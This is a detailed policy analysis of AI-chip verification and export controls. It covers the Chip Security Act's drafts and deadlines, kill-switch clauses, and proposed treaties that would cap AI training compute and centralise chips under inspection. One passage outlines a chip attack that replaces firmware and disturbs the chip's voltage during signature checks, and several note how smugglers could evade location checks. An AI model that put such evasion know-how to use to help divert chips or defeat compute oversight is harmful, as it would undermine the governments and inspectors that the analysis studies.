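Sealed hardware is harder to repair, because an enclosure that keeps out a technician hired to bypass the licence check also keeps out the owner's technician. Nearby authorised repair centres would shorten the wait for repairs, and spare chips would reduce its effects, but both cost money. Short licences also affect honest owners, whose chips stop working if a renewal is late.

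Location checks can give chip users more freedom if they replace a harsher restriction. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that in March 2026, after the Super Micro case, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider export licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Malaysia and its neighbours. For the Malaysian provider, losing access to new chips would be far worse than answering a daily signal.

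IFP extends this argument to stronger hardware, saying that if exporters could prove how customers use their chips, governments could safely allow sales to more countries. It compares the technology to the odometer, which it says helped the used-car market by showing buyers how far a car had travelled. Sellers learned to wind odometers back, so the comparison also supports IFP's demand for tamper protection.

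The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that chip security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partners. But the hardware IFP envisions does not exist. IFP proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

Even a working product might not persuade governments to relax their rules. O'Gara and colleagues expect officials to need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls, and probably to want other safeguards even then. They think verification is more likely to stop controls from spreading to new countries.

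The November 2026 rule extended export restrictions to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It isn't a fair test of the argument, because most chips there had no reliable verification, but it does show what officials currently reward. The exemption described in *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* (Asianet Newsable) depends on where a company has its headquarters and whether exporters file the required reports. For everyone else, officials decide case by case, partly based on how well the country enforces export controls.

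Verification has not clearly replaced inspections either, since Nvidia promised site visits along with its tracking requirement. CSIS recommends easier access for customers who volunteer for verification, which would test the argument directly. The Commerce Department could add such an exemption to the November rule, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

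## The timetable in United States law

No US law yet requires AI chips to show where they are, but the Chip Security Act may soon do so. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025. Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads a matching bill in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the combined bill.

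### The bill as introduced

The *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, sets deadlines for the Commerce Department. Most of them run from enactment, the day the bill becomes law. The last column below assumes enactment on 31 December 2026, only for illustration.

| Deadline | What Commerce must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days after enactment | Require location verification before export, and reports of diversion or tampering | 29 June 2027 |
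| 1 year after enactment | Assess further mechanisms and send Congress a report | End of 2027 |
| 2 years after enactment, then yearly for 3 years | Review new mechanisms and recommend any changes to export rules | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
| 2 years after completing the assessment | Require any further mechanisms it considers appropriate | End of 2029 |

The two-year period for the last deadline starts when the assessment ends, so if Commerce took a full year to finish the assessment, the stronger requirements could come as late as three years after enactment.

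In the first stage, Commerce could demand only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so companies would not have to install technology that does not exist yet. But the bill doesn't specify how capable an attacker the technique must withstand, so a check that a skilled smuggler could defeat might still comply. Companies with export licences would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

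The requirements would apply when a company exports a chip, sends it on to another country, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country. A Malaysian provider that already owns 10,000 H100s could therefore keep running them, but it might need to add a location check before reselling them. Chips already sold would come under the requirements gradually, as they changed hands.

The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, similar to the registry IAPS recommends. But it does not require this record, so Commerce could order location checks without a list of the chips that should respond.

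The one-year assessment would cover much stronger measures, including tamper protection, ways to verify what work a chip is doing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, possibly including operating licences. For each method, officials would have to estimate the effect on performance, the risk of new security flaws, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The cost estimate would be especially useful because FlexHEG's designers could not produce one for attacks by states.

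The annual reviews could recommend looser export rules for some countries, but only for chips that met the second-stage requirements. A buyer who accepted only location checks would not benefit.

### Changes before the committee vote

The House's July 2025 draft of the bill gave chip users more flexibility. It extended the time before the first requirement from 180 days to a year, and it let exporters use on-site audits, inventories, or certifications by US-headquartered companies instead of signal-based checks. But accepting audits makes the first stage less secure, because operators can prepare for them.

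The same draft added incentives, which Commerce would develop, for companies to adopt more secure mechanisms. These might include faster processing of their export licences. This could improve both security and flexibility, since exporters would get quicker approval in return for chips that are harder to divert. However, Commerce would still have to require any better mechanisms it considered appropriate, so the incentives would mainly reward companies that adopted them early.

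The draft appears to move the deadline for the assessment from one year to two, while leaving the report on the results due after one year. This is presumably a drafting error, and the June 2026 version sets both deadlines at two years.

Huizenga also drafted the Chip Security Act as an amendment to an earlier defence bill, but it did not become law that way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Office of Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*).

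According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's version would require exporters to use security mechanisms that could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so it kept the July draft's flexibility about methods. The office's summary gives no deadlines for these requirements.

The budget office expects the bill to cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention staff to investigate chips that fail a check, or money for landmark servers. If Commerce relied on signal-based checks, exporters or chip firms would presumably have to run the servers, and BIS would still be short of investigators.

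The office also expects Commerce to deny more export licences under the bill. This is a reason to doubt the sponsors' hope that chip security will lead to looser export controls, at least in the early years. But the prediction is weak evidence about trade policy, because the office does not explain it and its estimate concerns the federal budget.

### The draft of June 2026

On 28 June 2026, Huizenga's proposal became a proposed amendment to the new defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The amendment would add several steps before the first requirement.

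1. On the day of enactment, Commerce starts to assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion, and what they would cost.
2. Within 210 days, it reports its recommendations to Congress.
3. Within 270 days, it publishes proposed rules and asks for comments.
4. Within one year, it issues the final rules, and the first requirement applies.
5. Within two years, and then yearly for three more years, it assesses whether to strengthen the mechanisms.

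If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposed rules on 27 September and the final rules at the end of 2027. Commerce would have about three months to consider comments on the proposed rules before issuing the final ones. Chip users would get more warning than under the original bill, but location checks could start six months later.

The second stage also comes later than in the original bill. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after an assessment, so the first could arrive as late as the end of 2030 instead of 2029. After the last annual assessment, Commerce would apparently have until the end of 2033 to require them.

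This delay may reduce security only slightly, because the estimates by CNAS and Ansari suggest that more secure chips will not be widespread before mid-2029 at the earliest. The change from a duty to an option matters more. The original bill would require Commerce to mandate a stronger mechanism once it considered the mechanism appropriate, but the June draft would let it decide not to, which gives chip firms less reason to invest in the hardware beforehand.

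| Subject | May 2025 | 28 June 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | 180 days | 1 year | Flexibility for users |
| What a check must show | The chip's location | Whether someone has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Flexibility for users |
| Accepted methods | Any that verify location | Audits, attestations, signal checks and others | Flexibility for users and rule-makers |
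| Different mechanisms by region and party | No provision | Allowed | Flexibility for rule-makers |
| Link to Commerce's recommendations | None | Limits the first requirement | Flexibility for rule-makers |
| Reports of problems | Required | Optional, but a failed check can be enough | Unclear |
| Who supplies data for the chip record | Holders of export authorisations | Almost everyone in the supply chain | Security |
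| Stronger mechanisms | Required if appropriate | Optional | Flexibility for users and rule-makers |
| Advice on looser export rules | By year 2, for chips meeting second-stage requirements | By day 210, for chips with any approved mechanism | Flexibility for users |
| Waiver | None | Allowed under strict conditions | Flexibility for rule-makers |

Most of these changes favour flexibility, but some weaken security only slightly. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names. Signal-based checks are usually precise enough to tell whether a chip is in one of them. However, a chip could move from Malaysia to Thailand without authorisation and still pass a test that checks only for these destinations.

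Varying the mechanisms could also make enforcement more efficient by concentrating the stricter checks where smuggling is more likely. For example, Commerce might require signed replies to location checks from chips in Malaysia and accept yearly inventories from a large American cloud company in Germany. But smugglers could start buying in places with weaker checks, so Commerce would have to adjust the categories as smuggling routes changed.

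Commerce has discretion over the first requirement because it must impose it only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations to Congress. It could recommend strong checks for every risky destination, or recommend little and then require little. The mechanisms also have to be cost-effective and preserve US technology leadership, and a reluctant department could cite these conditions to justify a weak recommendation.

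The original bill requires a company to report only when it has credible information about diversion or tampering. The June draft lets Commerce drop this duty, but also lets it require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Slow networks can cause such failures even when a chip is where it should be. Commerce would have to allow a reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the mechanism. Without that time, reports about chips that were never diverted could easily overwhelm BIS.

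The June draft's clearest gain for security is its wider duty to supply information. Under the original bill, Commerce could demand data for its chip record only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June draft extends that duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. This could help officials follow chips through the small resellers that smugglers often use, although a dishonest reseller could still lie.

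The draft also lets more companies provide attestations. Commerce could accept them from companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and any other organisation it considered reliable. A Malaysian provider might qualify, but the draft specifies conditions only for American companies. Those companies would have to keep secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal, so they could not simply hand a broken server to an outside workshop.

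The waiver addresses the fear that foreign chips without security mechanisms will win customers from American firms. Commerce could use it only after finding that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that its other export-control powers have not solved the problem. Commerce would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice.

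### Progress through Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy and authorises most defence spending each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Congress regularly passes it, so legislators often try to attach bills that might otherwise never get a vote.

The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. That version contained no comparable restrictions on chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so Huizenga's June amendment was apparently left out.

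The proposal had more success in the Senate. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate version already included the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Kasanmascheff instead describes chip export restrictions as a proposed Senate amendment as of 23 November. The reports may refer to the same text at different stages, since the Senate had failed in July to begin debating its bill.

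The pressure grew in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and Nvidia came under scrutiny over its relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan support for adding stricter export controls to the defence bill.

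On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before. Eastland cites unnamed people familiar with the talks who said the three bills had undergone "minimal changes". Negotiators expected to release the full package within days, but it still had to pass.

The bill's chances were good because Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century. But the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. In 2025, it backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. The Korea Times reported in November that the administration had discussed the new measures with legislators but had not endorsed them. If the package does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce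 the bill.

### What the bill does about kill switches

The July 2025 draft added a clause about kill switches and geofencing (preventing a device from working outside an approved area), and the June 2026 draft kept it almost unchanged. Under the clause, nothing in the proposal directs Commerce to require these or other mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip.

The wording covers most forms of permissioning, including operating licences. A licence that the authority renews only for chips in approved countries is a form of geofencing. The wording would presumably also cover an enclosure that destroys the chip after a break-in. It would not cover location checks, seals and counters that only report a chip's use, unless they slowed the chip significantly.

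However, the clause means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require kill switches, and it does not forbid Commerce from doing so. Another clause in the June draft preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under other laws. A future administration could therefore try to make operating licences a condition of export, although companies would probably argue that Congress had not intended this. The bill does not guarantee customers that American officials will never switch off their chips.

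The sponsors also removed the most direct route to a second stage based on permissioning. The June draft no longer requires Commerce to assess methods for changing how illegally acquired chips function or for verifying a chip's work. Commerce may still study any other method it considers appropriate, which could include both of these.

Under a separate clause, the bill does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This gives chip owners more operational flexibility, because they can meet a software requirement without replacing their chips. It also means the first stage will probably depend on whatever security features existing chips have.

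The final text probably keeps the kill-switch clause, but this is unconfirmed because negotiators had not released the text by 4 December. Bloomberg's sources described the changes as minimal, and removing the clause would have provoked chip firms, which object more strongly to permissioning than to verification. Eastland's description of the agreed bill also mentions only location tracking or inventory monitoring.

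### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027. This would need a separate bill, because the Chip Security Act would not require Commerce to act on permissioning. The new bill could also override the kill-switch clause.

His proposal would come early in the official timetable. If the June draft became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would spend 2027 writing rules for location checks and would not have to finish its first assessment of stronger mechanisms until the end of 2028. Congress would be debating whether to let an authority stop chips before knowing how well the authority could locate them, which would be risky if licence renewals depended on location. But Petrie's more secure licensing chips would take two to four years to introduce, so an early decision could give manufacturers time to design them.

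The next Congress may be more receptive. Foster's party will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and people who support location checks may not support operating licences. Some Republicans who voted for the Chip Security Act in committee may have done so partly because it does not require kill switches.

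Foster's plan could also make foreign customers less willing to accept the first stage. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reassure these customers that it would not require kill switches, but Foster, one of its two lead sponsors in the House, plans to propose something very similar to them a year later. A Malaysian buyer could reasonably see location checks as preparation for operating licences, even if many legislators who support the checks would oppose the licences.

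### Rules that already vary by destination

The Commerce Department already applies different rules to different destinations. It considers sales of H200 chips to China case by case, under conditions it set in January 2026. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling H200s there, according to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. If the ban took effect at the end of 2026, it would last until at least mid-2028, about six months after the deadline for the Chip Security Act's first requirement.

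Commerce's November 2026 rule restricts shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. It also requires a licence for certain shipments to data centres elsewhere if those data centres supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China. This requirement depends on a data centre's customers as well as its location, so a chip could pass every location check even if it was shipped in violation of the rule.

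The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, whereas the Chip Security Act's June draft allows a year for its first requirement. Commerce could move quickly because the rule changes who needs permission to buy or use chips, without requiring new functions in the chips. But the rule relies heavily on what companies report about their customers.

The rule cannot fully control remote access either. Kasanmascheff explains that the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for remote access if the use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. This authority could cover the rental of computing power itself.

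If the final Chip Security Act still allows mechanisms to vary by region, Commerce could build on these categories. It could require location checks first in the five countries named in November and accept inventories elsewhere. It could also exempt buyers in those five countries from some licensing requirements once their chips have passed the checks for a year, which would give them a reason to accept the new technology.

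## Schedules proposed by researchers and for international agreements

The Chip Security Act is meant to help the United States find diverted chips. Several groups of researchers have drafted schedules with the larger aim of limiting how much computation anyone can put into an AI system. Export controls mainly restrict foreign buyers, but a limit on AI training must also bind American companies and, eventually, their Chinese competitors. Most of these schedules therefore end in a treaty.

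### Aguirre: from national rules to an international agency

In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre gives a four-step example of how governments could enforce two caps, one of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and one of 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The second cap is about the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

1. The US government asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap and urges other countries to do the same. If they refuse, it may lift the pause.
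2. Within about a year, US rules require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and operators to report how much computation their chips perform. Large clusters need regular permission from a remote "governor", which also receives data about their activity. Stronger requirements follow.
3. The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Operators now report to this agency as well as to their own governments.
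4. The chips report directly to the agency, which sets legally binding limits in consultation with the member countries.

Aguirre gives only one date, in the second step, and his wording, "within (say) one year", shows that it is a rough suggestion. He gives no dates for the stronger US requirements, the agreement or the direct reports.

The governor's permission is necessary for clusters with high-speed connections that can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10¹⁴) with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so the threshold in H100s is

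10¹⁸ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1,010

Aguirre does not specify the number format. H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 500 chips would reach the threshold if 8-bit operations counted.

A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would take 116 days to reach the registration level of 10²⁵ operations and almost 32 years to reach the cap. To exceed the cap within a year without asking the governor, a developer would have to combine about 32 clusters, each just below the threshold. This leaves a comfortable margin for error, at least until developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computation.

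Requiring permission within a year is ambitious, since it matches Petrie's optimistic schedule for firmware licences. Firmware may be good enough for Aguirre's second step, which applies to companies operating in the United States, where inspectors can visit. Firmware would be much weaker in the third step, when a state might want to remove the restrictions on its own chips.

The fourth step makes reporting more secure, because an operator could no longer alter the figures before the agency saw them. It also lets the agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety. This helps to explain how Aguirre's oversight could become "both more secure and more flexible". However, the flexibility is the agency's, and users would gain freedom only if it raised the cap.

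### Plan A: declarations first, remote halting later

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published Plan A in July 2026 as a story told year by year. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. The authors' estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a detailed summary for business readers (Hamamoto, 2026). Scott Alexander defended the plan against the charge that it would create a surveillance state.

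The agreement Hamamoto describes begins in 2029, when the United States proposes it and China accepts. Its first year relies on paperwork and inspectors. Owners of major data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their large purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, the two governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. The hypothetical Malaysian provider, with exactly 10,000 H100s, would fall just short of the threshold for the first declarations, but its chips would be included in the governments' count.

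Companies stop all new training during that year but may keep running existing models. Each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that no training is taking place. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Training resumes in 2030 under rules that make almost all AI research public.

If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world total, the total is 280 million and 1% is 2.8 million. That is more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. In the story, satellite images reveal about half of the untraced chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

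Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a slightly different figure, saying that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The post also reports the Plan A team's calculation that a country using the hidden 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement would therefore work only for a limited time, and its members would have to make AI safe before a secret project could catch up. The calculation calls for some caution, because a secret project could also use the research that Plan A makes public.

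Alexander's two posts add the provisions for chips, which come in this order.

1. Chip designers and factories sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check them. A customer needs further permission to resell chips.
2. The two governments find the existing chips, using sales records and the large power supplies that big data centres need.
3. Operators move the chips into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites". These must withstand cyberattacks, publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they run.
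4. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for the third step would take one or two years to prepare, compared with the two to four years that FlexHEG's designers expect for add-on hardware. The estimates are not quite comparable, because Plan A's devices would sit in buildings that foreign inspectors can enter and would not have to withstand tampering by smugglers working unobserved.

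The fourth step has no date. Alexander says in a footnote to the other post that the technology might not be ready in time, and that until it is, data centres could have "cruder kill switches" or be easy to stop in some other way. He does not describe the switches, but a way to cut a building's power would presumably qualify.

The story also contains a much cruder method that needs no secure chips. According to Hamamoto, China agrees to build its new data centres in Canada and the United States agrees to build its own in Mongolia, where each is exposed to the other's military. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the chips before losing them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Each country therefore knows that it would lose its own computing power if it defected. However, this method stops computers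 permanently and could start a war, whereas a chip halted by software can resume work the next day.

Giving both countries the power to halt chips makes the chips less reliable for everyone else. If operating licences provided that power, each chip would need signatures from both governments. If each government were unavailable 1% of the time, as in the earlier example of three authorities, a chip would be unable to get a licence about 2% of the time. A political dispute could block licences for much longer.

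Plan A's coverage could also widen to include consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so it does not cover them at first. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, governments would either limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if AI speeds up the economy.

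Unlike the other proposals, Plan A also includes dates for slowing AI development again and loosening the rules. Developers stop making AI more capable in 2035, when it matches top human experts, and regulators begin to relax requirements in 2040. These dates depend on the story's assumptions about AI progress, so they would change if progress were faster or the agreement started later.

### The draft agreement with deadlines in days

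Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, propose the most exact deadlines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

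The treaty's chip rules apply to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips in one place, or closely networked, with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the limit.

- Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country finds its covered clusters, moves them into declared facilities and submits a register of them. The register gives the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.
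- At least every 90 days, each country updates its register.
- At least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, the country notifies the treaty's technical body, which has to approve the move.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a developer could hardly break the ban using one unmonitored cluster. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls to a third every year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, when the treaty would have to cover single chips. They therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient.

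Completing the register within 120 days seems more achievable than moving the chips to declared facilities. The authors think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that locating the large ones would take days or weeks. Finding the smaller ones would depend on national authorities, who could examine sales records, interview technicians and require owners to report. Epoch AI, which had none of these powers, could trace only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips to a particular facility. Moving the chips is harder because the declared facilities may not have room for them, and the authors concede that building more capacity could take longer than 120 days.

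Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, provided inspectors had access. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

If Malaysia joined, this would be a heavy burden for the Malaysian provider. It could not move a rack to another building at the weekend without two weeks' notice and international approval. Its 500 faulty boards a year would still count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction, and the provider could not salvage parts from them without authorisation. These restrictions could all begin without new chip features.

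### Inspections now, on-chip methods later

The same institute's earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) distinguishes physical inspections that governments could start immediately, if they had access to data centres, from on-chip location attestation, which would work remotely but requires new technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this distinction. The inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and audit security, perhaps under an arrangement like START, the nuclear arms treaty that allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit each other's sites.

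Scher and colleagues explain that inspections have to come first because remote methods cannot do much about chips that nobody has found. The owners of those chips could refuse to install the firmware.

On-chip methods could later give users some freedom back. The treaty's members would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms because finer control would allow more safe uses of AI chips with fewer intrusive inspections. If the mechanisms were good enough, owners might no longer have to centralise their chips in declared facilities. The proposal uses CNAS's estimate that protection against states that would tamper only in secret would take two to five years to develop. Deploying it would take about four more years if owners had to buy new chips, or one to two years if engineers could retrofit chips whose locations were already known. Centralisation could therefore end after three to seven years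 with retrofitting, or six to nine with new chips.

These figures count from the start of serious work, and their source reported no significant progress at the time of writing. The article on centralisation also sets no date for relaxing the rules, so a government that joined would accept definite restrictions with only a possibility that they would later be loosened.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, supports this general order. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. Preparing to verify rules on how data centres develop and run AI would take a few years of "serious efforts", partly because engineers would have to build and install special verification hardware. This is encouraging for a phased treaty, but the timeline depends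 on efforts that governments have not yet made.

The treaty proposed by MIRI researchers contains no remote off-switch. Before a training run in the monitored range can start, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing. The technical body can also order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director can change the limits on training and cluster size immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

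A related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, which is about the simplest form of permissioning. Under its *Article VII*, inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that the chips stay off. The draft also lets the treaty's agency restrict the speed of connections between chips, which could allow them to run existing models while preventing large training runs.

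### Agreements built on FlexHEG

FlexHEG's designers have not proposed a treaty with deadlines. They say states could use their sealed processor to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users, enforce common safety rules, reduce the risks of military AI, and help preserve a balance of power. An agreement could cover all chips that matter for AI or only certain high-risk data centres.

Some researchers distinguish two kinds of international agreement. In the first, the chips only issue certificates, and the other countries decide what to do if a certificate is missing. In the second, the chips also block work that breaks the agreed rules.

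Suppose ten countries join an enforcing agreement and changing a limit requires seven signatures. This would protect chip owners from sudden changes, because no single country could tighten the limit and any four could prevent a change. But if the chips also needed operating licences with seven signatures, the same four countries could stop every chip by refusing to sign. The guaranteed minimum speed that the designers consider would reduce this risk, because chips could still run at that speed if countries refused to sign.

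The order of steps would depend on the hardware. A cautious schedule would begin with verification in a few data centres, using network cards and seals, and postpone enforcement until chips with integrated guarantee processors were widespread. The designers estimate that this could be several years after the cards were ready. Enforcement would also be a greater commitment for member countries, because if one later wanted to leave, its chips would still enforce the treaty's rules. Governments might therefore accept verification long before enforcement.

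### The schedules compared

The table includes the CNAS plan of 2024 and the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act, although both mainly serve export controls.

| Schedule | First step | Later steps | Dates | What triggers the next step | Who can halt a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS plan (2024) | Firmware licences for high-risk exports | Tamper-evident chips, then stronger defences | Estimate of 18 months to 4 years for adequate hardware | Better hardware becomes available | The authority that issues licences |
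| Chip Security Act (June 2026 draft) | Checks for diversion, by audit, attestation or signal | Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce chooses | First rules within 1 year of enactment; first assessment within 2 | Commerce's assessments | Nobody, unless Commerce adds this under other powers |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | A requested pause, then registration and permission for large clusters | Stronger US rules, a treaty, direct reports to an agency | About 1 year for the first US rules; none after that | Agreement among chipmaking countries | The remote "governor" |
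| Plan A (Hamamoto; Astral Codex Ten) | Declarations, inspections and a training pause | Whitesites, monitoring devices, cryptographic halting | 2029 to 2040 in the story; none for cryptographic halting | Confidence that little is hidden; technology ready | Eventually either the United States or China |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Register and centralise clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | On-chip monitoring, possibly with less centralisation | 120 days, then updates every 90; estimate of 2 to 5 years to develop on-chip methods | On-chip methods become secure enough | No remote switch; inspectors can refuse a training run, and the technical body can pause it |
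| FlexHEG-based agreement | Verification, probably in a few data centres | Wider coverage, then enforcement by the chips | Estimates for hardware only | Hardware ready; enough countries agree | Nobody under verification; the signing countries together under enforcement |

Only the Chip Security Act and the treaty proposed by MIRI researchers contain legal deadlines, and these won't start to run until the Act is passed or countries join the treaty. Plan A gives calendar years because it is a story. CNAS and FlexHEG's designers estimate how long the engineering would take, which is useful for planning but doesn't oblige anyone to finish by then. Aguirre gives timing for the first year and only the order of steps after that.

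The international schedules also depend on governments' willingness to negotiate, which engineering estimates cannot predict. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This preparation would shorten the delay if the two governments later wanted an agreement, without committing either to one.

The schedules differ most in where they start. The Chip Security Act begins with checks that hardly affect users and are fairly easy to evade, so each stronger mechanism is likely to take away some freedom. The MIRI treaty proposal begins with foreign inspectors, compulsory moves and two weeks' notice, which gives strong security early, and better chips could then relieve users of some of these duties. Plan A also starts strictly, with a complete halt to training, which then resumes under supervision. For users,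 Aguirre's claim that oversight can become both more secure and more flexible is therefore most plausible under a strict treaty, where they have the most freedom to regain. A company that faces only a daily location check would clearly lose freedom if it had to use sealed chips that need permission to run.

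## Moving from one stage to the next

Most new requirements will apply first to newly sold chips, so for several years regulators will also have to deal with older chips that cannot meet them. The size of that problem depends on whether a requirement needs new firmware, an added device or new silicon.

### What older chips can gain

A firmware update can add location checks, attestation or simple operating licences to many existing chips, but it cannot add missing hardware such as tamper sensors or one-time switches that disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an attack that exploits such gaps. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the manufacturer's signature, which can make a chip without protection against this accept the false firmware.

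Owners can sometimes add a separate device instead. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack system has eight slots for storage drives, and a small compliance processor in an empty slot could read the AI chip's memory. But when *Technical Options* appeared in 2025, Nvidia's confidentiality features blocked this, so the company would have to change them. The module that manages the server is also easy to replace, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

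Location checks therefore leave few legacy chips behind, while off-switches spread through the silicon leave all of them behind.

### How fast new chips take over

Let *S* be the computing power installed on the day when all new chips start to comply, and *G* the factor by which the total grows each year. After *T* years the total is *S* × *G*ᵀ. Legacy chips provide at most *S* of it, and less as they break, so their share is at most

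*S* / (*S* × *G*ᵀ) = 1 / *G*ᵀ

| Growth of installed computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Grows 2.5 times each year | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Triples each year | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
| Yearly sales stay at their 2025 level | 60% | 43% | 33% |

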